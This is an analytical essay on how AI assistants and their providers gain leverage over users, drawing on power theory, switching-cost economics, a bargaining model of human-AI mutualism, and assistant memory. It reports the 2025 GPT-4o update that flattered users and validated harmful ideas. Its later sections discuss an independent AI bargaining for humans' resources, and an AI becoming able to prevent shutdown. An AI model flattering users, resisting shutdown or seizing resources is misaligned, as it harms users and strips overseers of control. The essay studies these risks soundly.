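# How AI systems gain leverage over their users

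## How does power over someone differ from greater capability?

An AI system has leverage over its users when it, or the company behind it, controls something they need, such as a service, the information they go by, or the setting in which they make a choice. Most people encounter AI as an assistant, a system they use through conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some also use agents, which take actions for them, such as buying a plane ticket rather than only suggesting a flight. The company that runs an assistant or agent, called its provider, can change, restrict or withdraw it. Leverage is different from ability, which is where discussion of what these systems might do to people usually starts. The difference is easiest to see in two much simpler programs.

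A chess engine on a laptop beats even the world champion, but its owner can close the lid halfway through a lost game without affecting anything else in her life. The engine doesn't control her money or her access to anything, and she could download another for free. The program in an electronic door lock is far less capable. It compares the number on a badge with a list and draws back the bolt if it finds a match. But if a nurse's number is missing from the list, she cannot reach her ward, and being more intelligent than the lock doesn't help her get in.

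It hardly matters whether the lock counts as AI. Sparks and Jayaram use the term "rule by automation" for very simple rules as well as highly complicated calculations. The philosopher Seth Lazar agrees in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), and points out that scholars were describing diffuse accountability and power without due process in computer systems long before modern machine learning.

Political theorists distinguish *power to* from *power over*. Power to is what a party is able to do, regardless of whether anyone else is affected. Thomas Hobbes used this sense when he defined power as a person's present means to some future good, and Hanna Pitkin traced the word back to the French and Latin for being able (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). Power over is a relation in which one party can substantially affect another's interests, options, beliefs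 or desires.

Theorists disagree about how the two concepts are related. Some treat power over someone as one capacity among others, the capacity to impose one's will on people. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg held that the concepts are fundamentally different and that nobody should try to merge them. On either account, the chess engine can have many abilities without having power over anyone. The distinction is hard to draw in practice because the two often grow together. An image generator gives someone who cannot draw the power to make a picture, but it also lets the company that runs it decide which pictures she may make.

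### Dahl's definition and Lukes's additions

*The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines A's power over B as A's ability to "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Most later writers start from this definition or argue with it. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who makes drivers turn left or right when they would have gone straight does have power over them, whether or not he drives better than they do.

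Dahl then made the idea into a subtraction. Let *p1* be the probability that B does a certain thing if A takes some step, and *p2* the probability that B does it if A does not. The amount of A's power, which Dahl labelled *M*, is

*M* = *p1* − *p2*

His example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl mentions the book and politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred, and *M* is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him for not reading it, the chance rises to about 99 in a hundred, and *M* is 0.98. The professor is equally learned in both cases, but the second adds control over something Jones needs, a passing grade. Dahl called such a resource the *base* of power and distinguished it from the *means* of using it, which here is the threat. In these terms, leverage is power whose base is control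 over something the other person needs or values.

*M* does not depend on A's intentions, which makes it convenient for software, because software's intentions are disputed. But Dahl restricted the power relation to human beings and their groups and offices, so putting an AI system in A's place requires further argument.

Another problem with the test is that it works best when B visibly gives way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that much power is exercised earlier, when someone decides which issues come up for decision at all. Steven Lukes accepted this and added a third form of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). *AIgemony* (Bahrami, 2025) summarises Lukes's three "faces" of power as making decisions and controlling resources, setting the agenda, and shaping what people perceive, believe and want. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a hotel and gets three names,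 but a fourth hotel would have suited her better. The assistant has set the agenda, even though it refused her nothing and she has no complaint. If months of such lists have also led her to want the kind of hotel that appears on them, the assistant has exercised Lukes's third form of power too. This form is harder to detect, because while she is content with the list, her behaviour doesn't show whether anyone steered her.

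In 1974, Lukes tied power to its exercise and to effects that run against B's interests. By the second edition, in 2005, he described power as a capacity, "a potentiality that may never be actualized" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this later view, a provider that can close a user's account has power over her even if it never closes anyone's account.

### Three channels

Lazar's account fits AI most directly. He keeps Dahl's core idea and argues that A can exercise power over B in three ways, by affecting B's interests, B's options, or B's beliefs and desires. In his example, Alice wants trade secrets from Bob, who works for a rival firm. Breaking his arm would alone be an exercise of power over him, because it makes his life worse. Threatening to break it changes his options, since he can no longer keep quiet and stay unharmed. Hacking his computer so that it copies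 his emails to a server she can read also changes his options. She can change his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society.

Each channel corresponds roughly to a kind of thing an AI system or its provider may control. The interests channel corresponds to goods and services. Lenders, insurers and welfare offices use AI to decide who gets a loan, how much someone pays for home insurance, and who receives a benefit, and each decision leaves somebody better or worse off.

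A person's options depend on the environment in which they act. After Meta put a four-foot boundary around avatars in its virtual world, Horizon, users could no longer grope one another. The company did not have to forbid the act or punish anyone, because the software made it impossible. AI assistants similarly remove an option when they decline a request, such as one for a picture with a celebrity's face. Developers describe these refusals as aligning a model with human values. Lazar accepts that this is partly true and adds that the model is then also used to govern its users.

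A third way to have power over people is to control their information, which can shape their beliefs and desires. A search engine that ranks pages about a vaccine has to put one first, and Lazar argues that no ranking is neutral while people disagree about which information matters. An assistant that summarizes the pages makes more of these choices than a search engine does, and the reader sees fewer of them.

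The correspondence is inexact, since a provider that withdraws a service both harms the user's interests and removes an option. Separating the channels is still useful because a person defends herself differently in each: by finding another supplier, leaving the setting, or checking what she has heard against another source.

Lazar's definition is also wide. It counts Alice's honest evidence as power, and would count a good teacher's lesson too, whereas Lukes's 1974 formula would have excluded the lesson. The wide definition is useful because it lets us establish that power exists before arguing about whether it does harm. Finding that an assistant has power over its users is therefore not an accusation. It leaves open whether the power is justified, for which Lazar has separate standards, and whether it amounts to domination, which is a power to interfere at will without being held accountable.

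*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) also defines power as *one-way* control, which B cannot exercise over A in return. Users have some hold over providers, if only because they can stop paying. Lazar concedes in a footnote that some would let power run in both directions, and says this would change little in his argument. The two-way definition is more useful for understanding leverage because it lets us compare what each side stands to lose. The sociologist Richard Emerson's theory of dependence begins with that comparison.

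### Degree, scope and concentration

Lazar measures power in three ways. One is *degree*, which is how substantial and reliable one party's effects on another are. Choosing which advertisement someone sees is a low degree of power, and deciding whether she lives is the highest. His AI-era example is a car lease with automatic enforcement. Under an ordinary lease, a lender whose driver misses a payment has to collect the debt, which is slow and unreliable. Under a "smart contract", software that carries out its own penalty clauses, the car stops working until payments resume. Lazar argues that a more certain penalty influences the driver's decision just as a heavier one would. The lender has gained power without acquiring any new right against the driver, using very simple software.

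*Scope* is the share of B's life that A can affect. An assistant that reads its user's mail, keeps the calendar and does the shopping has far more scope than a program that recommends songs. Lazar expects scope to widen as people rely more on these systems, especially if language models become the main way to use every other digital service. Scope also helps explain why a chess engine has little power over a professional who prepares with it. The engine has some power by Lazar's definition, because it shapes her beliefs about which opening to play, but it affects only her chess, and she can check it against another engine.

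*Concentration* is the number of people over whom A has power, weighted by the degree and scope of that power over each. American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to inform decisions about detention before trial. Lazar writes that before such tools existed, no individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, could do so by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. Concentration can make tiny effects matter. Someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided country by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one of them but may still decide the election.

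The measures do not add up to a single score. Dahl had earlier faced the same problem with three similar measures: the change in probability, the range of responses, and the number of people who respond. He could almost always get each of ten students to come to a Friday afternoon exam, while the New Haven police could keep about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought any answer about which of them had more power would be arbitrary. It would be just as arbitrary to say whether a lender that can stop one man's car has more power than a feed that slightly skews what a hundred million people read.

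### Who holds the power

Whoever keeps the list of badge numbers decides whether a nurse can enter a locked ward, and the lock's program carries out that decision. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) generally takes the same view of software that mediates between people, such as a social media feed or a dating app. On this view, saying that the software exercises power generally means that it enables those who designed or deployed it to exercise power.

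With assistants and agents, the provider appears to hold this power. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, says that the provider can specify how the system responds, change this without the system's consent or resistance, and end the system altogether. He compares a provider with parents who employ a nanny. They can ask her to be stricter about bedtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire somebody else, whereas a provider can change the system's temperament overnight. In February 2023 Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from its companion app, Replika. People who had talked to their companions for months or years then described them as cold, or as a different person, and nothing they typed could undo the change.

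According to Lange, a provider controls the range of replies a system can produce, without necessarily foreseeing each one. A user who picks a name and a personality for her companion is choosing within limits the provider has set. His moral argument concerns products that invite personal attachment, but a provider has the same control over an assistant that drafts invoices. He adds that what looks like one system is often a combination of models, filters and memory stores, sometimes from several companies, and that somebody could change the system by revising any of these parts.

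Power can also belong to someone the user never deals with. If a hotel chain pays a provider to list its rooms first in an assistant's answers, the chain gains some influence over what travellers believe is on offer. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call such parties "shadow principals". In economics, a principal is the party an agent works for, and an AI agent that nominally works for its user may also reflect the objectives of developers, platforms or advertisers. The chain's power is more fragile because it lasts only as long as the provider honours the deal.

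Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the problem to get worse if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce, or the firms trying to unseat them, also control people's agents. They want users to control their own agents, running on models that the platforms do not own. Sally Hubbard's report for the Open Markets Institute, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, would accept a weaker alternative in which users at least understand when an agent is working for a corporation. Such disclosure would tell the traveller why the chain's rooms come first, but it would not give her control of the list.

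Lazar thinks an AI system can itself hold power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, it is able to do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. A program that applies pre-set rules fails the second condition, and usually the third. A system that has learned its behaviour, and that operates at a speed and scale its makers cannot effectively control, may meet all three. Lazar regards ChatGPT and Claude as "pretty clear cases". He adds that this kind of agency is much less than moral agency and implies nothing about consciousness. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and argues that the law should treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. It too describes its claim as functional and attributes no personhood to the systems.

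Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, rejects all of this. He defines agency as requiring an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a real alternative, a moment of conscious decision and responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their purposes from outside, that their output varies because developers built in random parameters, and that when a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer adjusts it like any other tool. In his view, calling these systems agents therefore draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy them for their own ends. Bahrami takes an intermediate position, arguing that AI is not an agent but has an "agential quality" that comes partly from how people use it and partly from the relative autonomy of its algorithms.

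Much of this dispute is about how strict the criteria should be. Rehak's list would exclude a system that lacks consciousness, but Lazar never required consciousness, so that part of the argument doesn't apply to his view. Rehak's picture of AI as narrow tools also fits less well now, because developers increasingly build on systems' capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, as Chai and Railton (2026) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI*. Rehak's worry about responsibility is better founded. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will use that attribution to limit their own liability. This is a strong reason to assign blame carefully, but it doesn't settle who is in control, since a company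 can be answerable for a system it has failed to control.

The main disagreement is over Lazar's third condition, and one of Lange's cases bears on it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the assistant began to flatter users and validate harmful ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic" and withdrew the update within days. The withdrawal counts against Lazar's reading of ChatGPT, because it shows that the provider could overrule its system once it chose to. But the assistant had already affected people for a few days before OpenAI corrected it. This case suggests that effective control depends on how soon a provider notices a problem and how fast it can act. If it does both quickly, the power is the provider's, but the longer it takes, the stronger the case that the system holds some power of its own.

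## When does dependence create leverage?

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of the relation between two parties, and that it comes from what one of them needs from the other. Sociologists in the 1950s often studied power in a town by ranking people by how much of it they had. Emerson thought this was a mistake. Someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to another, so saying that a person "has power" tells us little unless we also say over whom.

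A provider may have a lot of power over a freelance translator who does all her work through its assistant. It may have almost none over her brother, who occasionally asks for a recipe, even though the assistant is equally capable in both cases.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson's parties, A and B, can be people or groups, so A can be a provider and B a user. B's dependence on A, written *Dba*, rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B becomes able to get the same thing elsewhere. The cost of using an alternative counts too. A rival assistant that takes a month to set up reduces the translator's dependence less than one she could use this afternoon. Emerson defined A's power over B, *Pab*, as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He then set each party's power equal to the other's dependence:

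*Pab* = *Dba*

*Pba* = *Dab*

This power shows only when A asks for something that B would rather refuse. It can also extend to matters unrelated to what B needs. In Emerson's example, a person who depends on someone for love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, a provider could use the translator's need for its assistant to get her to accept advertising or to let it train new models on her documents.

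*Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) distinguishes two everyday meanings of dependence. It can mean that one thing varies with another, or that someone relies on another party for something that would be hard to give up. If an update makes an assistant chattier, all its users are affected, but those who could switch to another assistant in ten minutes hardly depend on it in the second sense, which is the one used here.

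Emerson defined A's *power advantage* over B as *Pab* − *Pba*. A provider usually has a large advantage over a single user, because losing her costs it one subscription. Both sides can still have power when the advantage is zero. Two casual friends may be evenly matched, and so may two people who cannot live without each other, but each person in the second pair has far more control over the other. Researchers who study firms distinguish dependence *asymmetry* from *joint* dependence, a distinction Gulati and Sytch (2007) credit to Casciaro and Piskorski. A software company that builds its product on one provider's model and brings in a tenth of that provider's revenue may have a fairly balanced relationship with it, in which either side could badly hurt the other.

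Laboratory experiments support the direction of these effects. *Social Exchange Networks*, by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, describes the standard design. Experimenters randomly assign participants to positions in a network, and connected pairs bargain over a fixed sum. A pair that fails to agree gets nothing. Participants can usually trade with only one partner per round, so someone with several possible partners can drop a stingy one. Yamagishi and Cook found in 1993 that participants in strong positions earned more, as a formal version of Emerson's theory predicted. That version was less accurate at predicting exact amounts, and it ranked ninth when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008.

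The experiments also mostly study people who negotiate binding deals. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* tested whether people use their power less when they trade favours without agreeing terms, and found partial support for this. Most users neither negotiate nor trade favours with a provider. They accept its terms or go without, so the experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

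### Four ways to restore balance

Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with, so they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend now needs his old playmate less and gradually starts getting his way, even if neither of them understands why.

Emerson thought unbalanced relations were unstable, because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker party looks for relief. One form of relief, which he called *cost reduction*, makes the stronger party's demands easier to bear but leaves the imbalance as it was. For example, a user who disliked the advertisements in her assistant's answers may come to see them as helpful tips. They bother her less, but she is just as exposed to the provider's next demand. Restoring balance requires changing how much one side depends on the other, and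 since each side's dependence has two parts, there are four ways to do it.

A user can become less dependent by wanting the service less. A man who talks to an assistant every evening, for example, may decide he doesn't need a nightly conversation. This *withdrawal* works, but he has to give up something he valued, and Emerson expected it mainly when the other options were unavailable.

A user can also find other sources. The translator might regularly use a second assistant, save her glossaries in a format any program can open, or translate a few pages a week unaided to keep the skill. Emerson compared this with home builders who all borrow from the same lender and so are ready to welcome a new lender.

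A user will find it harder to make the provider value her more. Emerson called this giving status, and noted that prestige is useful here because it is easy to give and many people value it highly. A famous programmer can offer praise that brings in customers, but an ordinary user can offer only her fee and perhaps some feedback.

Finally, users can make themselves harder to replace by acting together. A provider loses little when one nurse cancels her account, but it has to negotiate seriously with a hospital group that represents 20,000 staff. Experiments offer some support for this. Neuhofer and colleagues report that when Cook and Gillmore let two weak participants form a coalition against a stronger one, the weak participants did so more often when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the strong participant then divided the profits almost equally.

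Of the four, keeping an alternative ready is probably the most practical for a single user, because she can do it alone and keep using the service.

### What a provider can extract

Emerson did not specify how wanting something and being able to get it elsewhere combine to determine dependence, which he called an empirical question. His theory gives the direction of each effect but not its size. Economists who study switching costs do calculate sizes, and a simple example in their style shows what difference capability makes.

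Suppose an assistant is worth $100 to a user over the next year and a rival is worth $90. Switching would take time and trouble that she values at $5. Assume also that both assistants cost nothing to run and the rival is free. If she leaves, she gets $90 − $5 = $85, which is her outside option. Her provider can therefore take up to $15 from her, through a higher price, more advertising or worse terms, before she would do better elsewhere. Of that $15, $10 comes from having the better product and $5 from the switching cost.

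Now suppose the switching cost rises to 60, perhaps because the assistant has built up a memory of her work that she cannot transfer. Her outside option falls to 30, and the provider can take up to 70, even though neither assistant has become more capable. If both assistants then improve by 100, her outside option rises to 130, but the most the provider can take is still 70. She is much better off, because she keeps 130 rather than 30 even if the provider takes the full 70.

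| Value of assistant | Value of rival | Switching cost | User's outside option | Most the provider can extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 100 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 200 | 190 | 60 | 130 | 70 |
| 200 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 115 |
| 100 | no rival | – | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | no rival | – | 0 | 200 |

The lower rows show that capability matters when the rival doesn't improve by the same amount. If only her provider improves, the limit rises from 15 to 115. If there is no rival, or switching would cost more than the rival is worth, her alternative is to do without, and every gain in the assistant's value adds to what the provider can take. Albert Hirschman made a similar point about countries, in a passage Baldwin quotes, when he argued that the influence one country gains over another through trade depends on how much the other gains from that trade, because that is what it would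 lose if the trade stopped. A user who has a good rival available would lose only what the rival can't replace.

The 15 and the 70 follow a rule of thumb from Hal Varian's lecture slides, *Recognizing Lock-In*, that the profit from a customer equals total switching costs, including the new supplier's, plus any advantage in quality or cost. In the slides' example, changing internet provider costs the customer $50 and the new provider $25. The new provider can afford to cover the full $75 if it expects to make $100 from the customer, but not if it expects to make $70.

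Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, say a buyer faces a switching cost when she would have to repeat an investment, such as learning to use a product, with a new seller. In their simplest model, which has two periods, a seller can charge a locked-in buyer just under the rival's cost plus her switching cost in the second period. But sellers foresee this profit and compete for it by cutting the first-period price below cost by the full amount of the switching cost. Over both periods, the buyer pays no more than she would have without a switching cost.

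Shapiro and Varian (1998) get a comparable result for a monthly service in *Switching Costs*. The rival's opening discount just covers the switching cost, and a markup on each later month pays for the discount. With a switching cost of 60 and an interest rate of one per cent a month, the markup is only about 0.59 a month. So the 70 in the example is what a provider can take from a user who has already settled in, and she may have received part of it earlier as a discount.

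This compensation may not be complete. Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are on balance more likely to raise prices than to lower them. The customers who benefit from the low initial price may also not be the ones who pay the higher prices later. Varian points out that when manufacturers sell printers cheaply and cartridges at high prices, people who print very little come out ahead. Switching costs can be substantial even when customers have nothing to transfer. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate by Shum that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands.

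### When an outside option improves the deal

The calculation so far assumes that the provider sets its terms and the user either accepts or rejects them. If the two could bargain, a weak alternative might make no difference. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An outside option experiment* that an outside option changes the final deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and their prediction did well against the conventional one in the laboratory.

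In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea state the principle for a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at *h* and at a lower amount *l*, the price should be the larger of *h*/2 and *l*. A user choosing between two assistants is in the seller's position because she has two possible partners. When switching costs 5, the rival can offer her 85. That is more than half of 100, so she gets 85 and her provider keeps 15, as before. When switching costs 60, the rival can offer only 30. She would do better to ignore that offer and insist on an even split, which would leave her with 50.

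Under take-it-or-leave-it terms she may be left with only 30, so she can lose another 20 by being unable to haggle. A large company that negotiates its own contract is closer to the haggling case. The principle is only a benchmark, because Abreu and Manea show that the same game has other equilibria, in which the seller gets anything from *h*/2 to *h*.

### A bargain between humans and AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when dependence creates leverage between all humans and all AI systems. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. Several economists and heads of AI companies have hoped that humans and AI will have such a relationship for as long as AI needs human work. Mohseni uses a model to test whether that need would be enough to sustain the mutualism if the AI did not care about people. He models AI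 systems as if they pursue goals, but makes no claim about their inner states.

The two populations divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share *x*, and their payoff is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − e⁻ˢˣ

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. This is their baseline. AI raises *s*, which allows humans to reach the same payoff with less. If *s* = 4, they need only a quarter of the resources, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. Mohseni calls the share they need *x_h*, so here *x_h* = 0.25.

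The AI's output depends on three quantities. Its capability, κ, is how much it produces per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, ranges from 0, if it can produce nothing without humans, to 1, if it doesn't need them. The third, *x̄*, is the share of resources humans must receive to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on. The AI produces κ(1 − *x*) if the share humans receive, *x*, is at least *x̄*, and θκ(1 − *x*) if it is less. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff, and the weight on the human payoff, α, is its alignment. Setting α to zero isolates the effect of leverage.

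Without human cooperation the AI would keep everything and produce κθ. With an agreement it produces κ(1 − *x*), so it gains only if *x* is below 1 − θ. Humans gain only if *x* is above *x_h*, and the share must also reach *x̄*. A share that leaves both sides above their baselines therefore exists exactly when

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x_h*)

The AI's capability cancels out because a more capable AI gains more from cooperating but would also produce more alone, in the same proportion. Similarly, in the user's case, the provider's limit stayed at 70 when both assistants improved.

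With *s* = 4 and *x̄* = 0.05, the condition holds when θ is below 0.75. An AI with θ = 0.6 would give up as much as 0.4 of the resources to keep human cooperation, and any share between 0.25 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off. An AI with θ = 0.8 would give up at most 0.2, so humans cannot get back to their baseline by trading with it, whether its capability is 1 or 1,000.

### Agreeing to less than before

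Even when a mutually beneficial share exists, humans may not get it. In bargaining, they compare an offer with what they would have if the talks failed, which can be worse than what they had before AI. They might lose a conflict, or the AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni uses δ for the fraction of their earlier payoff that humans would lose if the talks failed.

Suppose δ is 0.3. If bargaining fails, humans are left with 70 per cent of their pre-AI payoff of 0.63, or about 0.44. A share of about 0.146 would give them that much, so they will accept anything higher. If an AI with θ = 0.6 offers them a share of 0.2, accepting gives them about 0.55. The AI also gains, since it produces 0.8κ instead of the 0.6κ it would produce alone. Both sides prefer this agreement to none, and no one has to break a promise or use force. But humans end up about 13 per cent below their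 pre-AI payoff.

A share of 0.3 would have left both sides above their baselines. The share they settle on depends on bargaining power, *p*, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. Mohseni uses John Nash's standard formula, which picks the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, weighted by their power. In this example, humans fall below their baseline once the AI's *p* exceeds about 0.54, and they get the share of 0.2 when *p* is about 0.77. As *p* approaches 1, their share falls towards 0.146.

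Mohseni also ran the model on 16,384 combinations of its parameters. The condition on θ held in 62.3 per cent of them, but bargaining without alignment left both sides better off in only 36.8 per cent. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities, but they show that an AI's need for humans is often not enough to make it offer them good terms.

The exact shares predicted here may be wrong, because they come from putting each side's payoff from failure into Nash's formula, which is close to the method that Binmore and colleagues criticised. The condition on θ still holds, because it depends only on which shares would benefit each side. In the example, both sides would still prefer a deal at the 0.2 share to no deal.

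### Does growing capability erode human leverage?

Mohseni concludes that exchange will stop protecting humans as AI grows more capable. Since capability itself drops out of the condition, Mohseni explicitly assumes that greater capability makes AI more independent and makes the losses humans can impose on it relatively smaller. AI's dependence on people would end if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing, but it may never end if new tasks for people keep appearing.

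The economics writer Noah Smith argues that there may still be well-paid work for most people even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that the work must be worth more than the resources people need. At θ = 0.9, human cooperation accounts for a tenth of the AI's output, but humans need a quarter of all resources at *s* = 4. Competition between AI systems for human partners doesn't close the gap, because no system would bid more than a tenth of its output.

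Economic growth is a better reason for doubt. If AI makes resources more productive in human hands, humans need a smaller share to match their old standard of living. Raising *s* from 4 to 20 cuts the share they need, *x_h*, from 0.25 to 0.05, and the AI can then be up to 95 per cent independent before exchange fails. Progress that reduces AI's need for people may therefore also reduce what people need from AI, and the premise depends on which falls faster. Mohseni answers that technology can only reduce people's need for land, food and energy up to a point, and that an uncaring, fully independent AI would still lose output on every unit it left to them. This is right about full independence but less persuasive about the period before it, which might be long.

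Once the AI is fully independent and humans can impose no costs on it, only its alignment can keep them above their baseline, and the alignment required rises with the AI's capability. Mohseni shows that alignment, α, must be at least κ*x_h*/(κ*x_h* + 0.63), where κ is capability. With *x_h* = 0.25, that is about 0.80 when κ is 10 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. They also assume that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on extra resources grows without limit relative to the value humans place on them. If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the requirement stops rising.

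Another objection is that very unequal partners stay together in nature, as animal cells do with their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. An AI that didn't need people might still leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then be no worse off than before AI, but expects an AI with open-ended goals to want the resources humans hold.

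Humans might also keep their leverage by being able to reduce the AI's output if bargaining fails. Mohseni measures this loss by γ, a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. Humans can stay above their baseline only if *x_h* is less than 1 − θ + γ. Against a fully independent AI, and with *x_h* = 0.25, they would have to threaten more than a quarter of that maximum. A threat to destroy a fixed amount of output weakens as the AI becomes more capable. If γ is 0.3 today, it falls to 0.03 after capability has risen tenfold.

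The most familiar threat, switching the system off, weakens only if the AI becomes able to prevent it or people become unwilling to carry it out. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything it produces, however capable the software is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people might become unwilling. If hospitals, banks and delivery networks rely on an AI system, an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop it and still find stopping it very hard, because it has no workable alternative. Institutions can follow Emerson's advice to cultivate other sources by maintaining independent backup systems, keeping staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsing transitions, all of which make stopping easier.

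Growing capability can thus plausibly erode people's leverage over AI systems, but only when it replaces their contributions or helps a system escape their control. Many gains in capability may do neither. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and power they use still requires humans.

### From populations to single users

One of Mohseni's results applies almost directly to the translator. If an AI needs something that it can buy from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the thing, because the groups undercut one another until none of them gains from selling. A provider likewise depends on its users as a whole, since it would close without revenue, but it hardly depends on any one of them, so its need for users gives a single user almost no leverage.

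People who control something scarce that the AI needs tend to fare better than others. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing. This group stays above its baseline with no alignment at all until the AI is about 92 per cent independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI is only half independent. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, and it disappears if both are set to the same levels as the group's. The example still shows how humanity could be above its baseline on average while most people were below theirs.

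The distinction between a baseline and an outside option also applies here. A user who keeps paying for an assistant shows that she prefers it to leaving now (her outside option), but not that she is better off than before she started (her baseline). The two comparisons are the same if she can cancel and go back to her old way of working. They differ if she has forgotten how to do the work, or if the colleague she used to ask has retired. They can differ even for someone who never used an assistant. If her bank closes its branches because most customers now deal with it through AI, other people's choices have made her outside option worse.

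The condition on θ doesn't carry over to individual users, because a user can often move to another provider, whereas humanity has no second AI population to turn to. She is protected if a good rival exists and switching is easy, and these conditions should also limit a provider's performative power, meaning how far it can change what its users do. The other party also differs. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, humans are bargaining with the people who control it, and α then stands for how much those people care about everyone else.

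Finally, bargainers in the basic model know what they would get if the talks failed, but the translator may not know how good the rival assistant is or what switching would involve. If she asks her current assistant, its answer affects how good she thinks her outside option is, and so how much she is willing to put up with.

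## How does control of goods and services create leverage?

A user's outside option can shrink without anyone acting against her. Suppose a translator starts using an assistant to look up idioms. In the first month, she could use a dictionary instead if the assistant became unavailable. Two years later, it drafts her invoices, stores her glossaries and keeps track of her clients' style preferences. She has cancelled her subscription to a terminology database, and the colleague who used to proofread for her has found other work. The provider has only run a good service. But if it now doubles the price, limits how many documents she can upload, changes how the assistant writes or closes her account, she has far more to lose than she did at the start.

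Leverage through goods and services usually builds up in stages: the service becomes useful, the user hands over tasks and records, her other ways of getting the work done lapse, and the provider can then change the terms. On Lukes's later view, being able to change the terms already gives the provider power, even if it never does so.

Capability matters most at the beginning, when a better assistant gives a user a reason to hand over more. Once she has done so, a fairly simple program can have the same leverage. For example, ten years of tax records in a format that only one accounting package can open would also keep her paying for that package. The provider doesn't have to mislead her, because she can understand her position perfectly and still accept a price increase if refusing would leave her worse off.

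### Stored memory

Memory is the clearest case, because it builds up as a person uses the service and she would lose it by leaving. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Each conversation a translator has with the assistant can make it more useful to her without making it more useful to anyone else. A rival assistant may be just as capable, but it starts with no information about her clients.

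In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) note that people in a relationship normally both forget, so old quarrels fade and people get second chances. But an AI assistant's records last unless somebody designs them to expire. They call the resulting imbalance "memory power asymmetry", in which one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine the history of a relationship far better than the other.

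The imbalance has four dimensions. *Persistence* is how long the records last, and *accuracy* is how closely they match what happened. *Accessibility* is how easily someone can search them, and *integration* is how far they connect across different times and topics. The translator may vaguely remember that a client once paid late, while her provider may hold the date, the invoice and the message in which she worried about her rent.

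Dorri and Zwick describe four ways in which this becomes power:

- *Strategic memory deployment* is choosing which past episodes to bring up. A financial assistant might remind a user in January that she regretted last January's impulse purchases. This helps her if the assistant serves her goals, but a provider that earned commission on loans could have it bring up something else.
- *Narrative control* is authority over what happened. If a customer disputes a change to her subscription, the company can produce transcripts, and she has only her recollection.
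- *Dependence asymmetry* arises when she leaves the remembering to the system. It can work without her memory, but she can no longer manage the relationship without its records.
- *Vulnerability accumulation* is the gradual build-up of a record of her fears, temptations and money troubles, which shows where she is easiest to influence.

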